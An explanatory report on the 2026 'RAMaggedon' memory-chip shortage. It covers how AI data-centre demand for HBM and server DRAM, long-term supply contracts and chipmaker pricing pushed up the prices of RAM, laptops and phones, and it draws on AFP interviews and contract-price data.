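# "RAMaggedon": how the AI memory shortage raised laptop and smartphone prices in August 2026

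## What was reported in August 2026, and the memory chips behind it

"RAMaggedon" is one of several nicknames for a worldwide shortage of memory chips that made laptops, smartphones and memory sticks much more expensive in 2026. RAM stands for random-access memory, the fast working memory in which a device holds the data it is using. Companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) were buying memory faster than chipmakers could produce it, so makers of consumer goods had to compete for the rest. Prices began rising in autumn 2025 and were still rising in August 2026.

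### The AFP report

On 2 August, the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran the full text of an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report as *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). The report describes In-Technology Services, a shop in Hong Kong's Wan Chai Computer Centre, an arcade of small vendors selling parts, gadgets and games consoles. The shop had pinned up print-outs of news articles about the shortage beside its price list. Wade Lam, the manager, told AFP that they were for customers who "don't know what happened".

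Ken Tam, manager of Videocom Computer, which specialises in custom-built PCs, gave the only before-and-after price. He said 16 gigabytes of RAM used to cost HK$300 to HK$400 (US$40 to US$50) and now cost HK$1,500, and that his business had halved since the increases began in September 2025. People who needed memory still bought it, he said, while the rest waited or chose to "lower their standards" and take a slower part. He attributed this to "a psychological barrier" customers face when something becomes so expensive so suddenly.

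Henry Wong, an investment banker whom AFP met at a shopping centre elsewhere in the city, added RAM to an older laptop instead of buying a new one with even better specifications. The laptop then ran so smoothly that he no longer wanted a new computer. He still had to buy RAM after its price had risen sharply, but far less of it than a new machine would have contained.

In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, AFP also spoke to Charles Brousse, a 30-year-old Belgian graphic designer who builds PCs for clients. He said prices for RAM, graphics cards and motherboards had reached "ridiculous levels". His small business, "PC & Chill", can't afford to buy parts in advance, so clients buy their own and he assembles them. Brousse thought the shortage was pushing people towards cheap laptops and away from desktops, which can last up to a decade, and he disliked the resulting waste. He was in Tokyo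 on his honeymoon, so his remarks are a visitor's impressions and not a Japanese retailer's figures.

Ellie Wang, an analyst at TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks chip prices, told AFP that memory prices across the PC and smartphone market were around five to six times what they had been a year earlier. Carmakers were also complaining that on-board computers had become more expensive. Samsung's chief financial officer expected the shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

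Publications spelled the nickname differently. AFP wrote "RAMaggedon". Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *DRAM Deficit* (2026), a University of Southern California page from February, used "RAMmaggedon", and Fortune (2026) used "RAM-ageddon" in June, when Apple raised its prices. The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* used the spelling closest to the biblical Armageddon. Some technology sites wrote "RAMpocalypse". In September, Gibson (2026), in *How the IT industry is dealing with RAMageddon*, still presented the word to South African readers as a new buzzword, though versions of it had been in print since December 2025. All of these names are slightly too narrow, because the chips that store files were also running short.

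### How much weight the Hong Kong figures can bear

The price of memory in Tam's shop rose from between HK$300 and HK$400 to HK$1,500. That is 3.75 to 5 times the old price, an increase of 275% to 400%. Wang's estimate of five to six times overlaps with that range only at five.

The two figures don't have to agree. Tam was talking about the retail price of a finished product, which also covers a circuit board, packaging, transport and the shop's margin. There was no reason for those costs to rise fivefold, so the retail price would be expected to grow by a smaller multiple than the price of the chips. TrendForce mostly follows what companies in the trade pay each other. AFP did not record which kind of price Wang meant, and its wording, "up around five to six times", could also mean six to seven times the old price, though that reading is less likely.

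Figures from the research firm Counterpoint provide a rough check on that. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), published in Korean on 5 November, reported them. Worldwide sales of DRAM, the chips used as main memory, came to about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369% more than a year earlier, or 4.7 times as much, and Counterpoint attributed the boom more to price than to volume. If volume grew at all, the average price must have risen to somewhat less than 4.7 times its level a year earlier. The average includes data-centre memory as well as PC and phone memory, so it cannot settle which reading of Wang's number is right, but it fits the lower one better.

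Deng (2026), in *In China's electronics hub, a memory chip crisis is hitting consumers hard*, reported that computer vendors across the border in Shenzhen were also raising their prices in July, after the cost of key memory products rose fivefold. In Hong Kong, Liu, in *Why SD cards and hard drives are the new 'digital gold'*, spoke to a photographer who faced prices of up to HK$3,000 for a professional memory card, three times more than he had expected. The price of the hard disks he used to back up clients' pictures had risen from HK$1,880 to HK$3,880, but this is weaker evidence about memory chips because hard disks store files on magnetic platters.

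Prices clearly rose, and the rough size of the retail increase is also clear, but the interviews don't establish an average price. Tam did not name a brand, speed or generation of memory, and his starting price was one trader's recollection. "Business has halved" might refer to customers, sales or profit. A shop that builds PCs to order is also about as exposed to the increase as a shop can be, because its customers see memory as a separate item on the bill, while buyers of ready-made laptops see only the total. The number of outlets that ran the story adds no evidence, since they reprinted one agency's interviews. *AI demand keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch*, Barnes's version for Euronews, garbled the opening scene by describing the products on display as informing customers and omitting the pinned-up articles.

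The larger gap is that the AFP report opens with price rises for laptops and phones but gives figures only for memory. Memory is only one of the parts a manufacturer pays for, so those figures alone don't show how much laptop and phone prices rose.

Price rises had been predicted months earlier. In November 2025, Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK ran *AI boom to chip in to price rises for phones, laptops* (2025), another AFP story. It quoted Lu Weibing, president of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, who expected "a significant increase" in retail prices in 2026, and William Keating, head of the consulting firm Ingenuity, who said "consumers will pay more". By 15 August 2026, in *Why Are RAM Prices So High Right Now?*, an explainer for the technology site Engadget, Cooper (2026) was asking when the price would come back down.

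### What the different chips do

Shops use the word "memory" for two different things. Engadget's *What's the difference between volatile and non-volatile memory?* gives the example of a laptop on sale with "16GB memory | 512GB SSD". The first number is RAM, the working space. The second is storage, here a solid-state drive (SSD), which keeps programs and files when the machine is off. When someone edits a photo, the computer copies the editing program and the picture from storage into RAM, makes the changes there, and writes the changed picture back to storage when the person saves it. Unsaved changes are lost if the power fails.

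The RAM in a PC or phone consists of dynamic RAM (DRAM) chips. Micron's *Introduction to Memory* (2025), a training course from one of the big manufacturers, explains that each chip has billions of cells, and each cell stores one bit, a 1 or a 0, as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. One transistor per cell lets the charge in and out. The charge leaks away quickly, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power stops. DRAM is nonetheless fast and fairly cheap.

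NAND flash chips store data. They trap electrons behind a layer of insulation, where they can stay for up to ten years without power. Flash is slower to read than DRAM and much slower to write. SSDs, phones, camera cards and USB drives all use it. People use "memory stick" for both a USB drive, which holds flash, and a plug-in strip of RAM, which holds DRAM; Ken Tam's HK$1,500 was for RAM.

DRAM itself comes in several forms:

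- DDR is the ordinary memory of PCs and servers. The letters stand for "double data rate", because, as SK hynix's *Diversification of DRAM Application and Memory Hierarchy* (2020) explains, it moves data twice in every tick of the computer's clock. DDR5 is the newer standard and DDR4 the older one. Desktop PCs take it as removable sticks.
- LPDDR is the low-power version, with less current leaking away in standby. Phones, tablets and thin laptops use it to spare the battery, and SK hynix also sells modules of low-power DRAM for AI servers.
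- HBM, high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections running through the silicon. It sits right beside an AI processor and feeds it data at a rate that ordinary memory cannot match. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) ranks it among the scarcest and most valuable kinds of DRAM.

Manufacturers solder LPDDR in place, and *DDR vs. LPDDR vs. HBM Wiki* (Nenni, 2025) lists it as not upgradeable. AFP interviewee Henry Wong's remedy therefore works only for a laptop with memory slots. Owners of phones and many thin laptops cannot add RAM later.

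HBM is a type of DRAM, although AFP contrasted it with "a type for computers called DRAM", as if they were separate products. The same few companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, which is why a chipmaker's shift towards HBM could leave less ordinary memory for everyone else.

### Gigabits and gigabytes

Chipmakers measure memory in gigabits (Gb), while shops use gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a 16-gigabit chip holds two gigabytes, and a 16-gigabyte stick needs eight such chips. The same arithmetic applies to HBM. Micron describes a 24-gigabyte stack that contains eight chips of 24 gigabits each. Mistaking the quoted price of a "16Gb" chip for the price of a "16GB" stick therefore understates the stick's price by a factor of eight.

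Tam's price of HK$1,500, or roughly US$190, for a finished 16-gigabyte stick was apparently below the industry's average price for the chips alone. Counterpoint put the average selling price of DRAM in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $243 for 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits). That average covers every type of DRAM, including what data centres were buying, and the whole of a quarter in which prices rose, while Tam spoke near its beginning. He may also have been selling older stock, or DDR4. Still, the comparison suggests that HK$1,500 was not an outlandish price for Hong Kong in August.

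### Who makes them

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM business. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) gives TrendForce's figures for the second quarter, the last full quarter before the AFP report. Samsung took 39.4% of worldwide revenue, SK hynix 24.9% and Micron 23.3%, for a total of 87.6%. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China came fourth, with 9.5%. Samsung's DRAM revenue rose from $37.3 billion in the first quarter to $61.0 billion in the second.

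The largest DRAM makers kept their ranking through the summer. According to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), the industry's revenue passed $192 billion in the third quarter, SK hynix grew fastest of the big three, and Samsung lost some share.

The flash market is less concentrated than the DRAM market. Samsung had 28% of third-quarter revenue, SK hynix 19%, Kioxia of Japan 15% and the Chinese maker YMTC 13%, according to Counterpoint figures in 권 (2026), *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. Phone manufacturers therefore had more suppliers to choose from for storage chips than for DRAM, though Counterpoint found that the major flash suppliers were also raising their average prices by double-digit percentages.

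### Contract, spot and retail prices

"The price of memory" can mean at least three things. The contract price is what a large buyer, such as a PC or phone manufacturer, agrees to pay a chipmaker for a set quantity over a set future period. The spot price is what traders, distributors and companies that assemble memory sticks pay for chips for immediate delivery. The retail price is what a shop charges for the finished product.

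Spot prices get the most attention because they change daily. Yet DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking division, estimates in its *FAQ* that only about 5% to 10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market. In a shortage, the spot price normally rises above the contract price as buyers without contracts bid for the little supply not under contract. In a glut, it falls below the contract price, and sometimes below the cost of production.

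Contract prices cover far more chips but are harder to observe. Because they are confidential, DRAMeXchange's analysts question buyers and sellers and publish only a high, a low and an average, according to its *Price Information Center*. They leave out special deals with a chipmaker's most important customers. Published contract prices therefore show the trend fairly well but are a poor guide to what any particular phone or laptop company paid.

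Tam's HK$1,500 was a retail price. Before a stick of RAM reached his counter, a company had to buy the chips, mount them on a board and sell the module to a distributor or a shop. Each of these businesses could still have been selling stock it bought when prices were lower.

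## How AI data centres took memory from phones and laptops

The factory that made the chips in Ken Tam's HK$1,500 stick of RAM could have used the same silicon for other chips. DRAM makers print their chips on wafers, silicon discs that each hold hundreds of chips or more, and a factory can process only so many wafers a month. Adding capacity takes years, so in the short run makers mainly choose which chips to print. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and companies rushed to build AI data centres, the makers gave more of their wafers to HBM, according to the late-2025 Reuters investigation *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*.

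### What an AI processor needs

Most AI calculations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and need a constant supply of data. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics explains that with ordinary DRAM, the processor spends much of its time waiting. The problem has been getting worse. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron engineer Raghu Sriramaneni said that the computing power of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while the rate at which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can supply them with data less than doubles. Designers have responded by packing more memory around each processor.

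TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes one such package, which the research firm took from a server with Nvidia's B300 processors. The package contains twelve DRAM chips of 24 gigabits each, stacked on a base chip, for 36 gigabytes in total. Eight of these packages hold 288 gigabytes, the figure Cooper uses for a processor of this class. That is as much memory as eighteen of Tam's 16-gigabyte sticks.

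Sriramaneni described a package from the newest generation with two GPUs and eight stacks of HBM4, each twelve chips high. Memory makes up roughly 90% of the semiconductor area in that package, more than eight times the area of the GPUs, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

### Why HBM uses three times as much silicon

A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5. Micron calls this the "trade ratio", and it is the most important number for explaining how AI affected the supply of ordinary memory. Micron attributes the ratio to a combination of HBM's design, its packaging and the difficulty of manufacturing it, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

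An HBM chip has less room for memory cells than a DDR5 chip of the same size because it has to send out far more data at once. An HBM3E stack has about a thousand data connections to the processor, and an HBM4 stack has about two thousand. The vertical connections between layers take up space on each chip, as does the separate wiring that lets many parts of the chip work independently. Each stack also needs a base chip, which passes data between the memory and the processor but adds no capacity.

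Stacking also increases production losses. A maker that sells DRAM chips individually can discard a bad one and sell the rest, but a fault in one layer can ruin an entire stack. If each chip in a twelve-chip stack has a 98% chance of surviving the stacking process, the chance that all twelve survive is 0.98¹², or about 78%, so more than a fifth of the stacks would fail.

Moderate overheads like these multiply into a large one. For example, if an HBM chip needed twice the area per bit, the base chip added one-twelfth, and 78% of the stacks worked, the ratio would be 2 × 13/12 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.8. These inputs are invented. Micron's talk, as ServeTheHome reported it, gave only the combined figure.

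The ratio is also rising. In March 2025, Micron put it at three for HBM3E and expected it to be higher for HBM4 and above four for HBM4E (*Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). In May 2026, Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of global operations, put it at "more than three", according to Otto's *Micron* (2026), an analysis for S&P Global's Visible Alpha.

All these figures come from one manufacturer, which benefits when investors and customers believe that supply will stay tight. Outside estimates of cost are consistent with them. TechInsights says in *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) that HBM costs roughly three times more to manufacture than conventional DRAM. The semiconductor newsletter mkwsemiconductors, in *Five Fun HBM Facts*, estimates 3.5 to 4 times for HBM3. Cost and wafer area are different measures, but HBM would be unlikely to cost three times more if it used barely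 any more wafer area.

### Moving ten wafers out of a hundred

If a wafer of DDR5 yields 3,000 gigabytes, then at a ratio of three to one a wafer of HBM yields 1,000. A factory that processes 100 wafers and moves ten of them from DDR5 to HBM would make 30,000 fewer gigabytes of DDR5 and 10,000 more of HBM.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 wafers | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| HBM wafers | 0 | 10 | +10 |
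| DDR5 output | 300,000 GB | 270,000 GB | −30,000 GB |
| HBM output | 0 GB | 10,000 GB | +10,000 GB |
| All DRAM | 300,000 GB | 280,000 GB | −20,000 GB |

Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made for AI processors replaces three gigabytes of ordinary memory. The factory processes as many wafers as before, but its total output in gigabytes falls by almost 7%. At the four-to-one ratio that Micron expects for HBM4E, the same ten wafers would yield only 7,500 gigabytes of HBM.

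The real shift was larger than ten wafers in a hundred. The mkwsemiconductors newsletter put HBM at 11% of all DRAM bits. If each of those bits takes three times the silicon, HBM uses 33 parts of silicon for every 89 used by other DRAM, or about 27% of the wafers. If the makers had used all those wafers for ordinary DRAM, they would have produced about 37% more of it. The calculation is rough because the newsletter's figure is from before the big price rises and the silicon ratio differs between generations of HBM, but it explains how HBM could reduce the supply of other memory so much with only a modest share of output.

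Phone and PC makers may still have had at least as much memory as before, because factories keep improving their processes and get more bits from each wafer. If the wafers in the example yielded 20% more after the change, the remaining 90 would produce 324,000 gigabytes of DDR5, which is 8% more than the original 300,000. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) forecast that industry-wide DRAM shipments would grow by around 20% in 2026. For ordinary memory to become as scarce as it did, demand had to grow as well, and much of that growth also came from data centres.

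### Ordinary servers and AI agents

An AI data centre contains a lot of memory besides HBM. Its GPUs work alongside central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, and each CPU needs its own DRAM. The operator also needs servers for databases, websites and storage. These machines mostly use DDR5, as new desktop PCs do.

Manufacturers underestimated how many servers their customers would buy. In March 2025 Micron expected the number of servers sold that year to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage. It later raised the forecast to 10%, and by December it expected growth in the high teens. The amount of memory in each server was also increasing.

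AI agents added to this demand in 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running a program and checking the result. The AI model runs on GPUs, but the programs it uses mostly run on CPUs. Nvidia unveiled a CPU for agents, called Vera, at the end of May. TechInsights reported that servers were moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU, and expected this to increase demand for DDR5 and LPDDR5 as well as HBM.

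The use of LPDDR in servers affects phone makers most directly, because it is the kind of memory they buy. Micron says its LPDDR server modules use a third of the power of DDR modules. Its latest module holds 192 gigabytes, and a rack of servers can contain more than 50 terabytes of LPDDR, enough for over 4,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

TrendForce estimated that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard plug-in modules for servers, would make up 51% of all DRAM bits produced in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). If HBM was still about 11% of bits, server modules took roughly 40%. Data centres would then have used about 60% of DRAM wafers, assuming that HBM needs three times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM. That share excludes the low-power memory they also used. Phones, PCs, cars, consoles and all other electronics shared what remained.

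HBM explains only part of the shortage, and by 2026 possibly the smaller part. Making it uses silicon that could otherwise go into ordinary memory, but data centres also buy ordinary memory for their servers.

### Memory's share of cloud spending

In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that DRAM and NAND flash would account for 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. TrendForce also expected the providers' total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

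These percentages count flash storage as well as RAM, and they don't mean that cloud providers buy 47% of the world's memory. They seem to include HBM, since TrendForce lists it among the memory products that cloud providers use and gives its rising price as one reason for the forecast. But a cloud provider that buys an Nvidia processor usually pays for the HBM as part of the processor's price. TrendForce must therefore have assigned part of that price to memory, and the percentages depend on how it did so.

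Higher prices also account for much of the increase. TrendForce expected the contract price of server DRAM to rise by about 270% during 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. When prices rise that much, a company can spend a far larger share of its budget on memory without getting much more of it.

The forecast for 2027 implies that cloud providers would spend about 9% less than in 2026 on everything except memory, including land, buildings, power equipment and the non-memory part of their processors. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, it reaches 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory accounts for 93 of the 2026 total and 202 of the 2027 total, which leaves 105 and 95 for everything else. Such a fall is possible, but it would be surprising during the largest building programme in the industry's history. TrendForce itself noted that the companies might respond by putting less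 memory into each system.

By 25 November, TrendForce had lowered its forecast for 2027 because some cloud providers had apparently started to reduce their demand for server memory and SSDs in the fourth quarter. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that other cloud providers quickly took up the DRAM, while total demand for flash was set to fall. The new forecast implies that worldwide memory revenue will grow by about 56% in 2027, whereas in the August forecast cloud providers' spending on memory more than doubled. The two are hard to reconcile unless cloud providers take a much larger share of the market, so the 68% was probably too high. The 47% for 2026 is more reliable because more than half of the year had passed when it was forecast.

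### The memory in Colossus

Cooper estimated that the AI processors in Colossus, the data-centre complex of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, contained 112,005,000 gigabytes of memory, as much as 14 million iPhones.

The division is correct if an iPhone has 8 gigabytes of memory (112,005,000 ÷ 8 = 14,000,625). Cooper's article gives a total of 555,000 processors, but the rows in its table add up to 580,000. If he calculated the memory from the individual rows, only the stated processor total is wrong. If one of the rows is 25,000 too high, the memory total is also too high, by at most 7.2 million gigabytes (25,000 × 288), or about 6%. In either case, the comparison with iPhones roughly holds.

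Dividing the total by 580,000 gives an average of 193 gigabytes per processor. That is less than the 288 gigabytes of the largest type and seems reasonable for a mix of older and newer processors. It also suggests that the estimate covers only HBM and excludes the memory attached to the CPUs.

Phones don't contain HBM, so the comparison understates how much silicon Colossus used. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the wafers that went into 112 million gigabytes of HBM could have produced about 336 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 42 million iPhones. This is an approximation because the ratio compares HBM with DDR5, not with the LPDDR in phones.

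No single data centre caused the shortage. Manufacturers ship more than a billion phones a year, compared with the 42 million phones' worth of memory in Colossus, which xAI filled over about two years. Phone makers were squeezed because several companies were building on this scale at the same time and planning to expand further. In October 2025 OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate project, which could require up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent company SK Group, said this was about double the world's HBM production at the time. The figure was an upper limit, not an order, but it gave chipmakers an idea of how much memory their largest customers might want.

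### How large buyers reserved supply

Cloud providers outbid phone makers for memory chips and also committed to buying them earlier. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. That same month SK hynix said it had sold all its chips for 2026. By mid-December Micron had agreed prices and quantities for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A laptop company seeking extra memory in summer 2026 was therefore competing for supply that other customers had largely claimed the year before.

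In 2026 the big buyers began to sign multi-year agreements. A typical Micron contract is "take or pay", so the customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the chips. According to *美光电话会*, 鲍's (2026) report on the company's earnings call, Micron had signed 26 of these agreements by the end of September. Some ran until 2031. Customers had backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, and had already committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027.

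Samsung did much the same. It planned to put 60% to 70% of its total capacity under long-term contracts and had completed deals with its five largest data-centre customers. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), written for the PC enthusiast site GamersNexus, collects these statements and similar ones from flash makers. SanDisk had assigned half of its 2027 output and two-thirds of its 2028 output to long-term agreements.

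Suppose contracts cover 65 of the 100 wafers in the earlier example, leaving 35 for other customers. If production falls five wafers short and the maker honours its contracts, the other customers get only 30. A 5% shortfall in production therefore cuts their supply by 14%. Some contracts also limit how far the price can rise, so buyers without one are more exposed to price increases.

Burke and colleagues may be right that the agreements are an attempt to end the cycle of shortage and glut that used to bring consumers cheap memory every few years, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't establish this. Samsung said it would keep enough capacity for customers without multi-year contracts, and Micron said its agreements covered customers "across end markets", which could include phone and PC makers. A large phone company with cash for a deposit might well get an agreement, but a small maker of cheap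 handsets or an assembler of memory sticks is in a much weaker position. The agreements probably also contributed little to the prices of August 2026, because TrendForce dates the ones with price limits from the second quarter, when the shortage was already severe, and many reserve memory for 2027 and later.

In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand and use the supply for AI customers instead. Crucial was a familiar name to people who upgraded their own PCs. Christopher Moore, a marketing vice president at Micron, later defended the company's priorities in an interview quoted by Information Age (2026), an Australian technology magazine. He said that all the manufacturers were rushing to serve data centres and "there's just not enough supply to go around."

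The end of Crucial did not itself reduce the supply of chips, and Micron still sold memory to PC and phone manufacturers. But shoppers lost a brand whose owner made its own DRAM. Companies that assemble memory sticks from other firms' chips have to buy those chips during the same shortage.

Micron's accounts provide more direct evidence of where its memory went. In the quarter reported in December 2025, shipments to phone and PC customers fell, while its two data-centre units and its automotive unit all shipped more. The phone and PC unit's revenue still rose by 13% because prices had gone up. The pattern was the same in the quarter to early September 2026, when the client business was the only part of Micron that shipped less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

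### Were the chipmakers "profit-hungry"?

AFP's report blamed the shortage partly on "profit-hungry chipmakers". The usual form of this argument is that manufacturers neglected laptops and phones to make more HBM because it is a premium product. That explanation fits 2025 quite well but fits the summer of 2026 badly.

To earn the most from a limited number of wafers, a memory maker should compare income per wafer rather than per gigabyte. In September 2025 analysts put the average price of Micron's HBM at almost four times that of its traditional DRAM (S&P Global, 2025), so an HBM wafer brought in about a third more money despite yielding a third as many bits. The price of ordinary DRAM then rose sharply, while HBM prices, which the makers had agreed in advance, stayed the same. By June 2026 TechInsights found the two selling at nearly the same price per bit.

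| | HBM price per bit (ordinary DRAM = 1) | HBM revenue per wafer (ordinary DRAM = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, S&P Global | almost 4 | about 1.3 |
| June 2026, TechInsights | about 1 | about 0.33 |
| 2027, if HBM rises 70–140% and ordinary DRAM stays level | 1.7 to 2.4 | 0.57 to 0.8 |

The right-hand column applies Micron's three-to-one ratio, and the last row uses the HBM price increase that TrendForce forecast for 2027. The table compares revenue, not profit. HBM would do worse in a comparison of profit because stacking and testing make it more expensive to produce.

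In mid-2026, a chipmaker interested only in that quarter's earnings would have moved wafers from HBM back to DDR5. *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment* (Mujtaba, 2026) mentioned reports that manufacturers might favour general-purpose DRAM over HBM because it now earned them more. Conventional DRAM evidently still had a higher gross margin than HBM in late September, when Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said only that the higher HBM prices agreed for 2027 had narrowed the gap.

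Memory makers kept producing so much HBM partly because they had signed contracts for it and couldn't quickly switch HBM production lines back. Micron also expected demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028. A supplier that failed to meet Nvidia's orders in 2026 to earn more from laptop memory would have risked losing a place in Nvidia's next generation of processors.

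Memory makers could also favour data centres while still making ordinary DRAM, because servers use it too. The link with profit is less clear here. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. In the quarter reported in December 2025, Micron's phone and PC unit had a gross margin of 54%, compared with 66% for its cloud unit and 51% for its other data-centre unit. By the autumn of 2026 the margin on consumer memory was 88%, according to Tom's Hardware, and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) put the figure for the whole company at 87%. Consumers were therefore at least as profitable for Micron as its average customer, yet they received less memory.

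"Profit-hungry" is a fair description of the prices. Micron chose to charge enough to raise its gross margin from 37.9%, in the quarter it reported in March 2025, to 87%. In July, even Chey called memory prices "abnormally high" and argued that they should come down for the chip companies' own sake (Morales, 2026, *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'*). The phrase is less useful for explaining who got the chips, because large, early commitments from data-centre customers explain more of the allocation in 2026 than any difference in margin does.

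### Causes other than AI

Memory makers already had little spare capacity when the AI orders arrived, most clearly in flash. Flash prices had been falling, and in March 2025 Micron was deliberately running its NAND flash factories below capacity, with wafer output down by a mid-teens percentage. It was also converting some idle equipment to newer processes, which it expected to reduce its NAND wafer capacity by more than 10% by the end of its financial year. Other flash makers had announced cuts too. The cuts made sense in a glut, but they left the industry with less capacity when data centres started buying SSDs in large quantities.

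The case that suppliers underinvested is weaker for DRAM. Micron planned to spend about $14 billion on plant and equipment in its 2025 financial year, much of it on facilities for DRAM and HBM. But the industry did misjudge demand. In March 2025 Micron expected demand for DRAM bits to grow by a mid- to high-teens percentage that year, and in December it raised that estimate to the low twenties. Suppliers had little stock left to cover the difference. TrendForce estimates that their DRAM inventories shrank from 13–17 weeks' worth in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks' worth in October 2025.

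Some of the extra demand came from outside AI. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave people and companies a reason to replace old PCs. Conventional data centres were due for new servers, and phones sold better than expected. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that the industry "was caught off-guard".

The retirement of DDR4 made the shortage worse for owners of older PCs. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one type of DDR4 the following year. Micron said in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4 and the phone version, LPDDR4, within six to nine months, and one of Reuters' sources said that the Chinese maker CXMT had ended most of its DDR4 production. AI was part of the reason, since HBM and DDR5 offered better returns, but so was competition from CXMT in cheaper DRAM. Giving up DDR4 moves wafers to newer products that old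 motherboards can't use, so owners of older machines ran short even as the output of newer chips grew. Samsung later extended its DDR4 production, according to two of Reuters' sources, and Micron invested in long-term supply from its Virginia factory for makers of cars and industrial equipment.

Hoarding also took some memory off the market. A DDR4 seller in Beijing told Reuters she was holding 20,000 units in the hope of higher prices, and a PC shop in Akihabara limited each customer to eight storage and memory products from 1 November 2025. Stockpiling can raise prices quickly in a market with only a few weeks' supply in reserve, but it began after the shortage did, and hoarders eventually have to sell their stock.

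## From chip prices to the price of a memory stick

Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which chipmakers and their large customers usually renegotiate every quarter. The talks often run far into the quarter they cover, and sometimes past its end. At the start of February 2026, chipmakers were still negotiating contracts with Chinese phone brands for the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026).

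Module makers, which assemble memory sticks, buy some chips from chipmakers under contract and others on the spot market. They and the shops they supply hold stock, so a stick on sale in August might contain chips that a module maker ordered in April and received in June, and its price might still reflect what those chips cost.

The delay can also disappear, because a shop that expects to pay more for its next delivery can raise its price the same day on the sticks it already has. If it has a full stockroom and few customers, it may instead hold its price for months.

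PC makers sometimes compete with shops for the same memory. In the second quarter of 2026, chipmakers were cutting shipments to both PC makers and module makers. PC makers that received too little had to pay more to either chipmakers or module makers, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, which carries a TrendForce release.

### Contract prices from mid-2025

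TrendForce forecasts contract prices around the start of each quarter and reviews the quarter about two months after it ends. The price rises usually quoted for the first three quarters of 2026 (90–95%, 58–63% and 13–18%) are all forecasts. They are quarter-on-quarter changes for conventional DRAM, which means all DRAM except HBM.

| Quarter | Forecast rise in contract prices | Rise given in the later review | Change in DRAM revenue, including HBM |
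|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 10–15% | no percentage | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 45–50% | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, later 90–95% | 93–98% | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | no percentage | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | no percentage | +24.5% |

Contract prices for most kinds of DRAM had started rising again in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* (2025). The main cause then was the retirement of DDR4 and LPDDR4X, which led buyers to stock up while they still could, as TrendForce's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) explained in July.

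Prices began rising steeply in autumn 2025. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) forecast a rise of 45–50% for the fourth quarter, and the review gave the same range. This match is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the forecast came out on 26 November, with only five weeks of the quarter left.

TrendForce's initial forecast for the first quarter of 2026 was much too low. StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* reported it as a price rise of 55–60%. PC sales in late 2025 then turned out higher than expected and left PC makers short of memory, while cloud providers and server manufacturers competed for the available supply. TrendForce raised the forecast to 90–95% on 2 February. Prices rose 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

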